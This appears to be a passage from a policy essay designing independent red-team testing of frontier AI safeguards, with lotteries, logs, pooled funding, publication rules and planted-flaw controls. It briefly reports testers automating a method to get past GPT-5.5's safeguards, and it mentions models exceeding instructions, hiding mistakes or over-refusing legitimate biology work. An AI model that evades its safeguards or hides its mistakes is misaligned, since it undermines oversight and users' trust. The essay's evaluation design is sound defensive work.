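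A lottery may pick the weakest of the ten teams, which is a real drawback when the danger is a biological weapon. The developer can also hire the strongest team, provided it registers that test too. But a lottery has the statistical advantage that the average result for all ten teams can be used to estimate the drawn team's chance of finding a flaw. If the teams find an average of 70% of a set of planted flaws, a randomly drawn team has a 70% chance of finding a similar flaw. That average would not reliably predict the performance of a team the developer picked, because the developer might have picked the one that found the fewest.

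No existing organisation seems to do this job. AISI has the expertise, but it depends on developers for access. A new nonprofit that accredits auditors could run the lottery, as long as developers did not control it.

### Fixing the version and the access

The developer gives the team the release candidate with its safeguards on. On release day, the outside body checks the released version against the hashes in the register. If they differ, the developer has to explain what it changed, and the team retests the final configuration.

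*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that a program could give testers. At the lowest, testers can only query the model and have minimal information about it. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information about it, and the highest adds full internal access, including the ability to retrain the model. The paper suggests the lowest level for minor updates, the middle one for significant jumps in capability, and the highest when a release decision depends on the result.

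The claim in the example is about people with ordinary accounts, so an attack counts against it only if it works through an ordinary account. The middle level of access is still useful because seeing the system's internals can help testers find weak points faster. Testers have only 100 hours each, while real attackers can share methods and keep trying for months after release. If the safeguarded model answers a request poorly and the helpful-only model does too, the cause is probably a lack of knowledge rather than the safeguards.

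The EU code also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. In a safeguard test, a developer that watched the attacks as they happened could block those particular phrasings before the testers finished, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Twenty working days, then a retest

According to the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The AEF-1 standard, a 2025 set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, states that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for substantially novel systems, as quoted by miclchen. Neither document makes 20 days an absolute minimum, but both treat a shorter test of a new system as needing a reason.

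A tester who works eight hours a day for 20 days has 160 hours. In the example, each tester spends 100 of those hours on attacks and the other 60 on adapting the tests, fixing bugs and analysing results. The code counts those last three tasks as part of the evaluation period.

If the team finds a universal jailbreak, the developer gets a week to repair the safeguards. The second team then has ten working days to test the repaired version. The team starts by repeating the original attack and close variations, then looks for new attacks. AISI could not complete this step for GPT-5.5.

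The register shows how many rounds the developer needed. A clean result in the fourth round is less reassuring than one in the first, because three failures have shown that the safeguards tend to have weaknesses.

The whole process takes nine weeks if there is one repair, including two weeks for the developer to review the report. Developers will say this is too slow, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues accept that longer tests take up staff time and can interfere with release schedules. Testers can save some time by preparing on an earlier checkpoint while the developer runs its own tests. Companies can also make room for longer projects when they want them, as OpenAI has done for Transluce's six-week pilot.

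### Recording failed attempts

The testers keep a log of every approach they try, how long they spend on it, how many tokens it uses and how far it gets. If they find nothing, the log is most of the evidence. A hundred hours of testing should reassure readers more if it covered 15 different approaches than if it all went into one bad idea.

The log should also include any software the testers build. OpenAI reports that in the GPT-5.5 test, AISI's experts used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build a program that reused their method of getting past the safeguards and kept applying it after the model blocked a request. Someone who tried the same method by hand might have given up and concluded that the safeguards worked.

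The outside body holds the log and publishes a summary. For instance, it could report that the team tried 15 approaches and the best worked on four of the 30 requests. This result would not refute the claim, but readers would learn that the safeguards are not perfect, and the next team would have somewhere to start.

### Paying from a pooled fund

The developer should not pay the testers directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding.

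The Forum could collect the money, but it represents the companies, so it should not decide how the fund spends it. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards. The fund needs the same rule about board seats.

In the example, each company pays a yearly amount based on its revenue, so its bill does not depend on who tests its models or what they find. The fund pays every team the same hourly rate, which removes the reward for results the company likes but also lets a lazy team earn as much as a diligent one. The outside body can deal with this by dropping teams that find too few planted flaws.

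### Publication by default

The outside body publishes the report 14 days after the testers finish it, unless the developer shows that a particular passage falls under one of three grounds for redaction:

- It would help someone repeat an attack or make a weapon.
- It contains a trade secret.
- It contains personal data.

The developer can't remove the conclusion, the version tested, the hours spent or the number of successful attacks. It can get one extension of up to 30 days to repair a serious flaw, and the register records the request. If the developer cancels the test partway through, the entry stays in the register with the cancellation date.

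Because the report may come out after the model does, the outside body adds one line to the register on release day, stating whether the testers refuted the claim and whether anyone has retested the final configuration.

### Measuring detection with planted flaws

Under these terms nearly every adverse finding should reach the public, so q is close to 1. Readers still need d, the chance that the testers would find a serious flaw. The outside body can estimate d with a positive control, by giving testers versions of the model with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws they find. In a small test of this sort in 2025, four teams audited a model with a hidden objective.

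Once a year, the developers' engineers prepare versions of existing models, each with one deliberate weakness in its safeguards. One version might have a classifier that stops scanning when a conversation gets very long. The engineers could also reintroduce weaknesses that a developer has already fixed, which is probably the most realistic option. The outside body discards any weakness that the developers' routine tests catch and draws 20 from the rest.

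Each of the ten teams attacks two of these versions and a third with no planted flaw, without knowing which is which. Each person gets 100 hours, as in a real test. The teams work on the developers' servers, because a model with weakened biological safeguards should not leave them.

Suppose the teams find 14 of the 20 flaws. The best estimate of d is then 0.7. Twenty is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. If the chance of a serious flaw in the new model was 30% before testing and q is 1, the earlier formula gives the chance that remains after a clean result:

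0.3 × (1 − 0.7) / [0.3 × (1 − 0.7) + 0.7] = 0.09 / 0.79 ≈ 11%

At the low end of the interval, the remaining chance is about 18%. More planted flaws would narrow the interval, but not very quickly:

| Flaws found | 95% interval for d | Remaining chance of a flaw | At the low end of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 11% | 21% |
| 14 of 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 11% | 18% |
| 35 of 50 | 0.56 to 0.81 | 11% | 16% |

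These intervals treat every search as independent. In the example, each team makes two searches, and a good team will tend to succeed at both, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The starting figure of 30% matters even more. Given how quickly AISI's experts got past GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, a reader might reasonably think that a new model has an 80% chance of a comparable flaw in its biological safeguards. A clean result with d at 0.7 would lower that to about 55%. The reader would have learned a lot from the test, but not enough to consider the model safe.

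The control would cost $900,000 if ten two-person teams attacked three versions each, for a total of 6,000 hours at $150 an hour. That is less than half a percent of the $200 million or more a year that Anthropic has agreed to pay Accenture. The testers' time may be harder to find than the money, since each of them would spend nearly eight weeks a year on the control.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

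Engineers can only plant flaws they can think of, and testers with similar training will probably think of them too. The real flaws that worry people most are those nobody has imagined. Planting a flaw may also leave traces, such as odd behaviour on related requests, that give it away.

If the testers are half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, d falls to 0.35 and a clean result leaves a 22% chance of a flaw instead of 11%. Nobody knows the right correction, but the outside body could estimate it over several years by counting serious flaws that turned up after release in models that had passed.

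The control might also underestimate the testers' ability. Each control version has just one planted flaw, while a badly protected model may have several, and the testers need to find only one to refute the claim. This makes very weak safeguards easier to catch, but it doesn't help much when a single obscure flaw remains.

The control can also reveal real flaws. If an attack works on a control version for some reason other than the planted weakness, the outside body should try it on the new model.

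### OpenAI's September 2026 principles

The example closely fits one of the four areas OpenAI's September guidance sets out for outside assessors. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants assessors with "grey box" access, roughly the middle level above, to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and whether they stop a model from giving people extra biological or hacking capabilities. Under the guidance, assessors should be able to "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards".

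OpenAI's guidance is more ambitious than the example in one respect, because it calls for assessors to examine whole safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions in the argument. The example tests a single claim about outside attackers, so it could not reveal, say, that nobody at the company reads its monitoring alerts.

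Like OpenAI's principles, the example gives developers time to fix flaws and lets them request redactions. But it sets a deadline for the fixes, and someone other than the developer decides on the redactions. Without a deadline, a developer can block the report by delaying the fix.

The largest difference is who picks the testers. OpenAI selected all four organisations for its November pilots. According to its announcement, the pilots' protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. These rules are worth having, and the outside body in the example would need rules on the same subjects, but they apply after OpenAI has chosen the testers.

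OpenAI could adopt much of the example on its own now, by registering tests, fixing publication dates and commissioning planted flaws. The lottery and the pooled fund need other companies to join or a government to require them.

### When time is short

If the developer can spare only five working days, the outside body should narrow the claim before it cuts anything else. The team could test a smaller set of requests, skip the study of the model's internals, write a two-page report and rely on the most recent yearly control.

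It should keep the register entry, the log and the publication date, which take little time and are hard to reconstruct later. It should also keep the test of the final configuration, even if only the last day is left for it, because a thorough test of a version that nobody will use is a poor substitute.

The logs from the control show how many fewer flaws the shorter test would find. Suppose that the teams found 14 of the 20 planted flaws in 100 hours per person but only six in the first 25 hours. For a test with 25 hours of attacks per person, d is then about 0.3, and a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 23%. The developer could still publish the result, but the report would have to include that figure, and a developer reluctant to publish it would have a good reason to run a longer test.

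Some releases don't need the full process. The EU code, for example, exempts a model from outside evaluation only if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than one already assessed. A minor update could reasonably get a few days of testing through an ordinary account, and models with new capabilities could get the full 20 days.

### Adding some evidence to a partner preview

A partner preview can't replace any of this, because its participants have their own work to do. But a developer could learn something about safety from it with little extra effort.

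The developer could first register the preview, answering Matheson's questions about who instigated it, who pays for it and what its commercial purpose is. It could then send every partner the same short form on a fixed date, asking whether the model had gone beyond its instructions, hidden a mistake or given dangerous help. The developer would publish the answers, how many partners it asked and how many replied. If 150 of 200 partners replied and none reported a problem, readers would know that 50 had not replied.

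Partners may not notice bad behaviour, so outsiders should also read a random sample of sessions, with the partners' consent and with confidential material removed. If they read 3,000 sessions and find no case of the model exceeding its instructions, the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.1% of sessions. That figure applies only to ordinary work by trusted partners and to behaviour that the readers would recognise. The developer could check the readers' skill by slipping a few known examples of misbehaviour into the sample.

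Partners such as university laboratories and drug companies could provide evidence about biological safeguards that attackers can't, by recording how often the model refuses legitimate requests. If it blocks a tenth of their normal work, the developer will come under pressure to loosen the safeguards after release, and the version that passed the test may not stay in use for long.
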